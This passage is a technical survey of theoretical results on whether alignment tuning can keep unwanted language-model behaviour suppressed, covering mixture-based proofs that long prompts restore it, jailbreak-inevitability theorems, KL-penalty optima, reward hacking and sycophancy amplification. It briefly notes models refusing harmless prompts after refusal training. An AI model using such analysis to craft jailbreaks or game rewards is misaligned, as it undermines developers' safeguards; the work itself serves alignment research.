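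Theorem 4 concerns best-of-N sampling, where a selector picks the best-behaved of N answers. The bad behaviour gets through only if all N answers come from P₋, which happens with probability wᴺ. To keep this probability near one, the prompt must make 1 − w about N times smaller than for a single answer, which takes (log N)/κ more sentences. For N = 100 and κ = 5, this is less than one sentence.

The proof has a gap here because it treats the answer that the selector picks from N draws of P₋ as an ordinary draw from P₋, which is correct only if P₋ never scores above its average. Suppose that P₋ writes bad sentences (score −1) 90% of the time and good ones (score +1) the other 10%, so its average score is −0.8. Among 16 draws there is at least one good sentence 81% of the time, and the selector will pick it, so the average score after selection is about +0.63 even when P₋ has all the weight.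 Best-of-N sampling can therefore be strong against a component that is bad most of the time, though it is weak against one that almost never behaves well.

### Why nonzero probability is not enough

In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues state the result for any behaviour with a finite probability, within the limits of the framework. Without the restriction to that framework, the claim is false. For example, a model might write a bad sentence with probability p each time, regardless of what came before. The behaviour then has nonzero probability, but that probability stays at p however long the prompt is.

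This model has no ill-behaved component of the kind Theorem 1 requires. If a component with weight α always wrote bad sentences, the model would produce n bad sentences in a row with probability at least α for every n. The actual probability is pⁿ, which eventually falls below any positive α. At p = 1%, for example, it is 10⁻²⁰ for ten sentences. A component that is bad only most of the time cannot meet both of the theorem's conditions either, because Theorem 1 would then guarantee a prompt that makes the model worse, and no such prompt exists.

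One can still split the model by the first sentence it generates, with P₋ covering all texts that open badly. P₋ looks very bad before any prompt, but after the first sentence it generates text exactly as P₊ does, so it is neither persistent nor distinguishable.

Two models can therefore have the same rate of bad behaviour under ordinary use and respond very differently to a prompt. An example is the independent model with p = 1% and a mixture that puts 1% weight on a writer who produces bad sentences 90% of the time and 99% on a writer who does so 0.1% of the time.

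| Prompt | Next sentence bad, mixture | Next sentence bad, independent model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One bad sentence | 81% | 1% |
| Two bad sentences | 90% | 1% |

These models differ in whether one bad sentence makes the next more likely, so counting bad answers to single questions would not tell them apart. Human writing surely has this pattern to some degree, since people who insult a reader once tend to do it again. A model that has learned from human writing is therefore probably more like the mixture than the independent model, though how closely it resembles the mixture is an empirical question.

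Wolf and colleagues show that the result still holds if κ shrinks as the text grows, in proportion to 1/n^η with η below 1. The evidence then accumulates more slowly but still without limit. With η = ½ in the earlier example, the guaranteed length rises from four sentences to about sixteen. If the evidence fades so fast that no text can provide more than, say, 10 nats in total, no prompt can raise the odds by more than a factor of e¹⁰. A component with a prior weight of one in a million could then never exceed a share of 2.2%.

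The theorems have other acknowledged limits. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, so extending it to a harmful answer of several pages would require scoring larger blocks of text, with different values of α and κ. Real judgements about behaviour are also more ambiguous than a fixed score for each sentence.

The lengths are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may also work. This weakens the suggestion, which Wolf and colleagues call a silver lining, that a cap on prompt length might protect a well-tuned model. Because κ is only a lower limit on the average evidence per sentence, a prompt with stronger evidence per sentence might bring the behaviour back even if the cap is below the guaranteed length. To guarantee protection, a developer would need an upper limit on the evidence in any sentence a user could write.

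### The two arguments together

Putting numbers into the reweighting proof and Theorem 1 gives a mixed result on whether ideal tuning can keep a behaviour from returning, although together they seem to imply that it never can. The calculation below is based on the two arguments and is not a published theorem.

Assume that on every prompt the reward for a bad reply is lower by Δ than the reward for any other reply, and that training reaches the exact optimum. As *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) sets out, the reweighting formula holds for every fixed query separately. The odds of a bad reply after any prompt x are then

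$$\text{odds}_{\text{tuned}}(x)=\text{odds}_{\text{ref}}(x)\times e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose a long prompt raises the probability of the bad behaviour to 99% in the reference model, or odds of 99 to 1. At Δ/β = 6, the tuned model's odds are 99 × e⁻⁶, or about 0.25, so it produces the behaviour in about 20% of replies. At Δ/β = 20, the rate is about two in ten million. With β = 0.1, a reward gap Δ of only 2 gives Δ/β = 20.

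The KL-penalised optimum applies the penalty anew to the reply after each prompt, so a longer prompt helps the attacker only while it raises the reference model's odds of a bad reply. Those odds stop rising once P₋ has all the weight. If P₋ itself replies well 1% of the time, they never pass 99 to 1. In the picture behind Theorem 1, tuning instead lowers α once and leaves the components alone, so a slightly longer prompt could overcome any such penalty. At κ = 5, for example, four more sentences would offset a factor of e⁻²⁰ on the prior odds.

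The tuned model's rate of bad replies therefore depends on how consistently bad the reference model becomes:

| Bad replies in the reference model after the prompt | Tuned, Δ/β = 2 | Tuned, Δ/β = 6 | Tuned, Δ/β = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12% | 0.25% | 2 in a billion |
| 99% | 93% | 20% | 2 in 10 million |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 96% | 0.002% |

If no prompt can raise the reference model's probability of a bad reply above 99%, then at Δ/β = 20 no prompt can raise the tuned model's above two in ten million. By Theorem 1, the tuned model then has no persistent ill-behaved component left, although every bad reply is still in its support. Reweighting individual replies can therefore leave a behaviour possible while removing the component an attacker needs to bring it back.

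Under these assumptions, long prompts restore the behaviour only if the penalty is weak, as in the column for Δ/β = 2, or if the component almost never gives a good reply. For a prompt to produce bad replies half the time at Δ/β = 20, the reference model would have to give a good reply to it only about twice in a billion tries. At Δ/β = 6, one good reply in 400 is rare enough.

The remaining possibility is that the penalty did not carry over to such prompts. The assumption of a perfect optimum is weakest here, because few training prompts are long runs of bad text. If nothing the model learned carries over to a prompt, it still behaves like the reference model there, which is 99% bad in this example. Partial transfer may be enough, though. To bring 99% down to 1%, the penalty must have the same effect on that prompt as a Δ/β of about 9.2.

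*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that, at the optimum, the gain in average reward on a prompt equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the tuned and reference models, one in each direction. This sum measures how far tuning has to move the distribution on that prompt. With a Δ/β of 6, it is about 0.06 nats on an ordinary prompt, where the reference model misbehaves 1% of the time. On the long prompt, where the reference model misbehaves 99% of the time, it is about 4.8 nats, or 80 times as large. Training may never have included such long prompts.

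### A theorem that starts from surviving harmful outputs

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a mixture of writers. It divides each prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the wording that asks for it. An attacker may change the query but must keep the concept. The model's outputs are longer passages, called explanations, whereas Wolf and colleagues used single sentences.

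In an earlier result in the same paper, Su and colleagues bound a pretrained model's error on prompts with harmful concepts by its overall error divided by the share of such prompts in the data. A model that reproduces its training distribution well must therefore also reproduce the harmful part, unless that part is very small. Meta's classifier marked about 0.2% of the documents in the Llama 2 training data as harmful. If that were the share of harmful prompts, a bound of 0.001 on the overall error would guarantee only that the error on harmful prompts is below 0.5. Su and colleagues argue that the true share is higher, because the classifier scored documents line by line and would pass most lines of a harmful recipe.

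For the main theorem, fix a harmful concept and let the model have m possible explanations, of which h are harmful. An attack succeeds if the harmful ones together reach a probability of at least t. The threshold t is small, since an attacker can ask repeatedly and needs about 1/t attempts to get one harmful answer. Su and colleagues then make two assumptions. The first is that alignment leaves harmful explanations in the support and that the model continues to give mostly relevant answers. The second is that the attacker can shift the model's output distribution by up to a distance d towards harm. They prove that an attack succeeds with probability at least

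$$1-c\,\big(1-\Phi(a+d\sqrt{m-1})\big),\qquad a\approx\frac{h-1-(m-1)t}{\sqrt{(m-1)\,t\,(1-t)}}$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is over the models that training might produce. The constant c measures how strongly these models concentrate in the safest region, compared with an even spread over all possible output distributions.

For example, take m = 101, h = 21, t = 0.1 and d = 0.05. Then a is 3.33, the argument of Φ is 3.83, and the expression in the outer brackets is about 0.00006. If training spread the models evenly (c = 1), an attack would almost certainly succeed. At c = 1,000 the lower bound on the probability of success is still about 94%, but above roughly 16,000 it falls below zero and gives no information. Alignment training is meant to concentrate models in the safe region, which raises c. If it always puts the model beyond the attacker's reach, c is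 large enough that the bound gives no information. The paper heads the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but that claim depends on the premise that training fails to concentrate models in this way.

The result also depends heavily on what is assumed about the attacker. In the mixture framework, Bayes' rule determines how much a prompt can change the model's output. Su and colleagues instead assume that the attacker can move the output a given distance d, and their proof counts a model as breakable whenever its output lies within that distance of the harmful zone. They allow distance measures such as total variation, which count how much probability moves. On such a measure, raising harmful outputs from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1% is hardly a larger change than raising them from 0.1% to 1%. A prompt that works by shifting odds needs about 30 nats of evidence in the first case and 2.3 in the second. Strong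 suppression therefore makes an attack much harder under Bayes' rule, but makes almost no difference under this assumption.

Su and colleagues call the KL regularisation "exactly the problem", because any harmful explanation in the support of the supervised fine-tuned model remains in the support of the optimum. They therefore propose changing the reference distribution for harmful prompts.

For the exact optimum with a finite reward, they are right about the support. But their success criterion depends on the total probability of harmful outputs, which the KL-penalised optimum can bring close to zero, as they acknowledge. Dropping the KL term would not empty the support of a real network either, since the softmax gives every output some probability. The KL penalty does guarantee a limit on how far outputs can be suppressed, which depends on the range of the reward and on β. Their criticism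 of the KL penalty is strong where the reward penalty on harmful outputs is small compared with β, and very weak where it is twenty or thirty times larger than β.

Their argument also requires that supervised fine-tuning left the harmful outputs in place. Fine-tuning does keep the probability of these outputs above zero, but it does not necessarily preserve that probability, as Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan showed with an idealised learner.

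### Other results from 2025 and 2026

Several later papers keep the Bayesian mechanism but revise the account of which prompts work. In *Blink of an eye* (2025), a model's safeguards fail when the unaligned component gives the text so far a much higher probability than the aligned component does. Because only the ratio matters, an effective prompt may be text that neither component would normally write, provided that it is far more improbable under the aligned one. According to *Blink of an eye*, this also explains why monitors that flag low-probability text catch some attacks.

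*Why is prompting hard?* (2025) considers how to prompt a predictor of coin flips to produce 70% heads. The obvious prompt is a sequence with 70% heads, but the best prompt depends on the sequences the predictor trained on and can be quite untypical. To see why, suppose the predictor has seen only coins that land heads 70% of the time and coins that do so 80% of the time, in equal numbers. After seven heads and three tails, the odds favour the 70% coin by about 1.3 to 1. After ten tails in a row, they favour it by 58 to 1, although neither coin is likely to produce such a run. Similarly, in the mixture of writers, typical text from P₋ dependably shifts the odds, but a much shorter prompt may do the same. This is another reason to read the lengths in Theorem 1 as upper bounds.

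*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as a condition on a Bayesian predictor and derives criteria for the tasks on which an optimal prompt can and cannot succeed. Some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights. For example, if every coin in the coin predictor's training data landed heads between 40% and 60% of the time, its forecast is always an average of numbers in that range, and no sequence of flips will make an ideal predictor forecast 90%. Likewise, a long prompt can select and reweight what a language model has learned, but it can restore a behaviour only if some component of the model already produces it.

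Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, ask whether a trained network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. They prove that many standard designs, including GPT-type transformers, are almost always surjective, however they are trained. The exceptions are a set of weight settings with measure zero. The result does not require the model to be a mixture of components, and it needs no assumptions about the training data.

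The reason lies in a common arrangement called pre-layer normalisation. Each block of the network takes an input x, rescales it to a standard size, applies some function f, and adds the result back to x:

$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The rescaled input is bounded, so the term f(LN(x)) is too, and the block adds only a bounded correction to its input. Reaching a target y requires an x equal to y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is a continuous function of x that maps a large enough ball around the origin into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. (This version of the argument uses the small constant that real implementations add to keep the rescaling continuous.) Stacking such blocks preserves surjectivity. Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that without rescaling the input and adding the original back, neither softmax attention nor the simple two-layer networks inside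 a transformer are almost always surjective.

Unlike the model with independent bad sentences, a network of this kind cannot ignore its input completely. But the theorem's inputs are the vectors of real numbers into which the network converts tokens, and a user can only type tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts. These correspond to a finite set of points in a continuous space, and the input that produces a given harmful answer may lie between them. Someone who holds the weights can feed in such vectors directly. However, Jiang and Haghtalab caution that the theorem does not guarantee that even an attacker with the weights could find the input with a feasible amount of computation.

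## Whether real training runs meet the conditions of the proof

The proof that the ideal tuned model is a reweighted reference model depends on several conditions that practical training often breaks. Breaking some of them leaves unwanted behaviour more common than the formula implies, while breaking others makes it rarer or removes the lower bound on its probability.

### Stopping short of the optimum

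Training starts at the reference model and ends when the developer stops it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the route a model takes under gradient ascent on average reward, without a KL penalty. If answer i has probability p_i and its reward exceeds the model's current average by a_i, then over training time t

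$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Suppose the model gives a bad reply with probability p, and that a good reply earns a reward of 1 and a bad reply earns 0. The right-hand side is then 2p(1 − p), so the pressure on the bad reply weakens as the reply becomes rare. Cutting p from 1% to 0.01% takes about 5,000 units of training time, and cutting it from 0.01% to 0.0001% takes about 500,000 more. A KL penalty slows the fall in p further.

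In real runs, the model also learns only from the answers it samples. In a run of a million samples, a bad reply with a probability of one in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and rescales their rewards within the group. This strengthens the signal from a rare bad reply, but a group in which every answer earns the same reward gives no signal. Training against common insults can partly suppress rare ones too, because the network uses the same weights for both. Still, a run that stops early will usually suppress rare behaviour less than the formula implies.

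In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The reweighting formula produces such a curve when the rewards of the reference model's answers are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is s, the optimum gains s²/β in reward at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2·KL). But each point on this curve is the optimum for a different β, whereas a training run keeps β fixed, and the formula does not describe the path it takes. The Bayesian account therefore does not explain why real runs follow the square-root pattern, and the pattern does not show that they reach the optimum.

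A network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for rewards of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest. Suppose training can reach only two models. One gives varied answers, 95% of them valid, at a divergence of 1 nat. The other repeats a few answers, 99.9% of them valid, at 8 nats. Each model's score is its average reward minus β times its divergence. With β = 0.1, the varied model scores 0.85 and the repetitive one 0.20. With β = 0.001, they score 0.949 and 0.991, so training favours the repetitive model. When the network is limited, a small β therefore pushes training towards removing good answers along with bad ones.

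### How training code estimates the penalty

Nobody can sum the KL divergence over every possible text, so training code estimates it from sampled answers. Let u be the probability of a token under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. The two common estimators are

$$K1=-\log u,\qquad K3=u-1-\log u$$

The K1 and K3 estimators both give the correct KL divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. Training code can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or put it in the loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works out the gradient for each combination. When the model trains on its own fresh samples, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient of the KL penalty.

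The two-reply model shows why a correct average is not enough. Suppose the reference model is rude 10% of the time and training has already cut this to 1%.

| Estimator | Value for a polite reply | Value for a rude reply | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | 0.095 | −2.303 | 0.071 |
| K3 | 0.004 | 6.697 | 0.071 |

With K1 in the reward, a rude reply receives a bonus of 2.3β, which pulls its probability back towards 10%, as the KL penalty should. With K3 in the reward, the same reply is penalised by 6.7β, although it is already rarer than under the reference model, and the penalty grows as the reply becomes rarer. This error pushes the model towards removing anything that has fallen below its reference probability, including good answers. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with K3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly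 or completely at all four values of β they tried, from 0.05 to 1.

When the K1 estimate of the KL divergence is used as a loss term, its gradient averages zero, so it adds noise without acting as a penalty. Several runs that used it this way became unstable.

GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. Those runs were stable, but K3's gradient for each token is that of the forward KL divergence, which has the reference model first, whereas the proof assumes reverse KL. A decomposition of forward KL in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows how heavily it penalises dropping a behaviour. Cutting a behaviour from 5% to one in a million adds about 0.49 nats of forward KL, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The same cut adds 0.051 nats of reverse KL, and complete deletion barely increases that figure.

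For a reply of one token, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a different optimum:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

Here λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If rewards span a range R, no answer's probability can fall by more than a factor of 1 + R/β. At R/β = 30, every answer keeps at least 1/31 of its original probability, compared with 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the original penalty. In the two-reply model with β = 0.1, the rude reply keeps a probability of 0.9%, compared with 0.0005% at the original optimum. With large groups, GRPO's rescaled rewards would reduce the 0.9% to about 0.01%. Longer replies have more tokens at which the model can switch to other behaviour, so the probability of a whole reply can fall further. Even so, K3 in the loss pushes towards much less suppression than the original penalty.

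The measurements fit this, though they concern mathematics and science rather than unwanted behaviour. Shah and colleagues found that putting K3 in the loss gave more varied output and a lower forward KL from the reference than putting K1 in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports worse results with forward KL in tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL keeps more variety than mathematical reasoning needs. Shah and colleagues also got better scores with K1 in the reward, whose average relative advantage over K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science for Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05.

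Training often reuses answers from a slightly older version of the model, so the estimate of the KL penalty needs a weight to correct for the difference between the two versions. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's KL term omits this weight, so in general its gradient does not match the intended objective. The direction of the error depends on how the model has changed since it wrote the answers.

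Developers may also clip the log ratio log(π/π_ref) to between −τ and τ, so that rare samples with extreme values do not destabilise training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that clipping reduces sampling noise but changes the objective, and that more data does not correct the change. The K1 bonus for a suppressed answer normally grows without limit as the answer becomes rarer, which creates the floor on its probability, but clipping caps the bonus at βτ. In the two-reply model with β = 0.1 and τ = 5, the bonus cannot exceed 0.5, which is too little to offset a reward gap of 1, so the best model under the clipped objective gives the rude reply a probability of exactly zero. Clipping therefore pushes towards removal when the reward gap is large compared with βτ, although a real run would approach zero only slowly.

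### Runs without a penalty

Many recent training recipes have no KL penalty. Most of them use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. The developers of one such recipe, DAPO, argued in 2025 for dropping the penalty to let the model explore more and to save memory. By 2026 the practice had spread to training for tool use. A lecture in the RLHF Book lists GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3, which don't use a reference model. The developers of TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, tested a small penalty but dropped it because it lowered the reward, although it made collapses less severe.

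These choices do not automatically carry over to preference tuning. According to the same lecture, rewards checked by a program are harder to exploit than learned reward models, so developers have less need for the penalty. Some recipes now limit how far the model drifts from the version that generated its training samples, rather than from a fixed reference. Like PPO's limit on each update, this does not meet the proof's condition.

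With β = 0, the ideal model gives zero probability to everything except the highest-scoring answers, but real runs need not drift that far. In the OLMo 2 run mentioned earlier, which started directly from the base model, the reward climbed without a steady rise in the KL divergence. One explanation comes from *RL's Razor*, a 2026 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that the lecture summarises. They found that when several solutions to a new task earn a high reward, training on the model's own samples tends to settle on one close to the starting model. Lambert similarly explains that such training can leave old abilities in place because the model can move one cluster of answers towards the rewarded region without changing the others.

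The effect of having no penalty therefore depends on the reward. If a behaviour lowers the reward, there is no longer a lower limit on its probability, so training pushes towards removing it. If the reward ignores a behaviour, training puts no direct pressure on it. For example, a program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct solution that also contains an insult.

Replacing the reference model during training has a similar effect to lowering β. Zhang and colleagues update the reference model periodically so that the trained model can move far from its starting point. If each round reaches its optimum, m rounds with the same reward multiply the original distribution by exp(mr/β). With R/β = 5, one round can reduce a behaviour's probability by a factor of at most about 150, while six rounds can reduce it by a factor of up to e^30, or about 10^13. Every round preserves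 the support, but repeated rounds can make a behaviour too rare to matter.

### Targets that concentrate on a few answers

Models tuned with a KL penalty often give the same few answers repeatedly, which researchers call mode collapse, even though the penalty is meant to preserve variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) infers from the optimum's full support that a KL-regularised model cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution. The claim about support is correct, but a distribution can give every answer some probability and still put almost all of it on one.

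In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trace mode collapse to the target distribution itself. The reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty determine this target, and common settings concentrate it. For example, a program might reward any correct solution to a problem equally, whether the model uses algebra or geometry.

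| Solution | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, by algebra | 1 | 0.2000 | 0.9988 |
| Correct, by geometry | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.7998 | 0.0002 |

Algebra is a thousand times as likely as geometry both before and after training. The geometric solution has become five times as likely as it was, but almost every answer now uses algebra. Small reward differences can concentrate the target much further. If geometry earned 0.9 and β were 0.01, there would be about one geometric solution for every 22 million algebraic ones.

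The two causes of concentration affect unwanted behaviour differently. A small β tends to remove it in practice, because any answer with a lower reward than other answers to the same prompt becomes negligibly likely. Equal rewards don't reduce a bad habit's share of the rewarded answers. If 1% of the algebraic solutions contain an insult and the program ignores it, 1% of them still do after ideal tuning, and insulting solutions have become five times as common overall.

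Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of the small-β result. When the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β, the KL-regularised optimum puts probability arbitrarily close to 1 on a single strategy. In their experiments, the accuracy of Qwen and Phi models fell abruptly late in training under five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. Different solution methods also became increasingly hard to elicit by prompting. This is closer to removal than a change in the most common answer would be, but the models were losing useful strategies, not an unwanted one that training had singled out.

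Researchers disagree about why variety is lost. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises, because that direction penalises missing part of the target only lightly. GX-Chen and colleagues report that changing the target restores variety with either direction of KL penalty, and that both directions fail without the change. If a network can represent the target exactly, minimising the divergence in either direction gives the same result, so the argument that the target is the cause is stronger in that case. The direction matters when the network cannot represent the target exactly, as in the example with only two reachable models.

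Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse inevitable, even with a KL penalty and among answers with equal rewards. But their theorem covers only the reward term. A correctly computed KL penalty on an answer grows as the answer's share rises above its share in the reference model. At the optimum, this restores the reference model's proportions among answers with equal rewards.

The proposed remedies choose a different target:

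- MARA, the method of GX-Chen and colleagues, rescales rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to every high-reward region. They tested it on language models and on models that generate chemical formulas.
- Li and colleagues add a term that matches the model's probabilities within each group of samples to a distribution based on their rewards. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, solution quality rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%.
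- Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region and their method found all four.

These methods preserve variety among good answers, but they can also change how strongly training suppresses bad ones. Without a KL penalty, the method of Sinha and colleagues trains the model toward probabilities proportional to reward. An outcome with zero reward then has a target probability of zero, so the target removes it entirely. But if a polite reply earns 1 and a rude one 0.1, the target makes 9% of replies rude, far more than an exponential reweighting with a small β would.

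### Rewards with extreme errors

The reweighting formula requires a finite Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that equal true quality plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A reward with a heavy upper tail makes Z infinite for every β, so the reweighted distribution does not exist.

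The proof modifies the reference model so that answers with a reward above a threshold t appear with frequency 10/t. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, however high the threshold is. The next table gives the resulting KL divergence when the reference model's chance of a reward above t is t⁻³ (a heavy tail) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

| Threshold t | Frequency of extreme answers | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
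| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward has a heavy tail, a model can gain a large average reward with almost no increase in KL divergence by producing an extremely high-scoring text once in 100,000 answers. The other 99,999 answers are those of the reference model, including its unwanted behaviour. Breaking the proof's conditions in this way therefore tends to suppress the behaviour less. Kwa and colleagues consider this outcome likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. When β is fixed, they expect both the reward and the divergence to grow, and the effect on quality depends on how training proceeds.

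By contrast, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality can rise without limit as β approaches zero, provided it has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring evidence about those models, but light-tailed rewards do not guarantee light-tailed errors, and the errors are probably not independent of quality. A model with a limited text length has a finite number of outputs, so its rewards are always technically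 bounded, but the practical safeguard is a reward with a small range, such as the 0 or 1 from a program that checks answers.

### Many steps in an environment

The proof treats an answer as a single choice. This is harmless for ordinary text, even though the model writes one token at a time, because the model only adds each token to the text so far. But an agent that browses websites or runs programs also receives results that it does not choose.

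Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, extend the formula to trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states:

$$\pi^*(s_{0:T})\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_{0:T})\,e^{r(s_{0:T})/\beta}$$

Applying the formula to whole trajectories treats the environment's responses as part of the model's distribution, so it reweights chance outcomes as well as the model's choices. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0.5, or a gamble that pays 1 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing. The reference model picks each half the time, and β is 0.1. The trajectory formula gives the gamble a share of 94%, because it gives extra weight to trajectories in which the gamble paid off. But the agent can't change the gamble's odds. When the KL penalty covers only its choice of action, the optimum depends on the expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.1, and the agent gambles 1.8% of the time.

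Every action still keeps some probability at this second optimum, so the multi-step setting alone doesn't tend to remove an action or suppress it less. But more steps give the model more chances to misbehave. In the earlier three-answer example, the harmful answer had a probability of 0.004% at β = 0.5. If an agent faces a similar choice independently at each of 1,000 steps, it makes the harmful choice at least once in about 4% of runs. Tool results also enter the context and, like a user's prompt, can shift the odds between behaviours.

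Hwang and colleagues do not change the model's weights. They run several copies of the agent, estimate which are likely to earn a high reward, and repeatedly drop weak runs and duplicate strong ones. In tests on online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, this beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat training with GRPO. The method imitates the result of tuning only by selecting among runs, so any behaviour missing from the selected runs remains fully available in the model.

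### Prompts outside the training set

The objective covers only the training prompts, so the proof does not give an optimum for any other prompt. The model's behaviour there depends on how the network generalises.

The effects of training clearly generalise to some extent. Shah and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems, but the way they applied the KL penalty affected scores in college physics, chemistry and biology. In *RL's Razor*, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's data, predicted how much performance models lost on earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. Neither result shows that suppressing a particular behaviour on the training prompts also suppresses it on new ones.

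Tang and colleagues measure one part of the problem, the mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those in deployment. If ρ_label and ρ are the two prompt distributions, their coefficient is

$$C_{\mathrm{prompt}}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\mathrm{label}}}\left[\left(\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\mathrm{label}}(x)}\right)^2\right]}$$

The upper bound on the reward model's error is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on how the prompts in deployment differ from those in the labelled data. If adversarial prompts make up 1% of the labelled data and half of the prompts in deployment, with no other difference between the two, the coefficient is about 5. A reward model with a typical error of 0.05 on its training data, on a scale from 0 to 1, could then have an average error of up to 0.25 in deployment, even before tuning changes the language model's answers. If deployment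 includes a kind of prompt that the labelled data lacks entirely, the bound gives no guarantee.

Poor coverage usually leads to less suppression, as with the long prompts discussed earlier, where the penalty does not carry over. It can also lead to more suppression, for example when a model that learns to refuse dangerous questions also refuses harmless ones that resemble them.

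## Comparisons of what models produce before and after tuning

If tuning only reweights the reference model, anyone with that model and the reward can predict how often a behaviour will appear after tuning. They sample answers from the reference model, weight each by exp(r/β), and check whether the behaviour's share rises or falls. The clearest such comparison is of a behaviour that preference tuning often makes worse.

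### When tuning makes a behaviour more common

Sycophancy is a tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For example, a sycophantic model might agree with a user who says they think unused muscle turns into fat. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which KL-penalised tuning makes models agree with such mistakes more often.

Let g(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the mistake and 0 if it does not. Under the exact optimum, the average of g is the reference model's average of g·exp(r/β), divided by Z. Since Z is itself the reference average of exp(r/β), subtracting the original rate of agreement leaves a covariance:

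$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here p is the share of agreeing answers under the reference model, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among those answers, and m₀ is the average among the rest. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient.) Tuning therefore increases a behaviour exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀, that is, when the behaviour is over-represented among the reference model's high-reward answers. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the change small when the reference model almost always or almost never agrees, unless m₁ and m₀ are very different.

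When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. At smaller β, a few answers with unusually high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose the reference model agrees with the mistake 30% of the time and every agreeing answer receives a reward of 1. Of the correcting answers, 90% receive 0, and the other 10% receive 3 because they explain the point especially well.

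| KL coefficient | m₁ | m₀ | Share of agreeing answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tuning | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| β = 2 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 34% |
| β = 1 | 2.72 | 2.91 | 29% |
| β = 0.5 | 7.39 | 41.2 | 7% |

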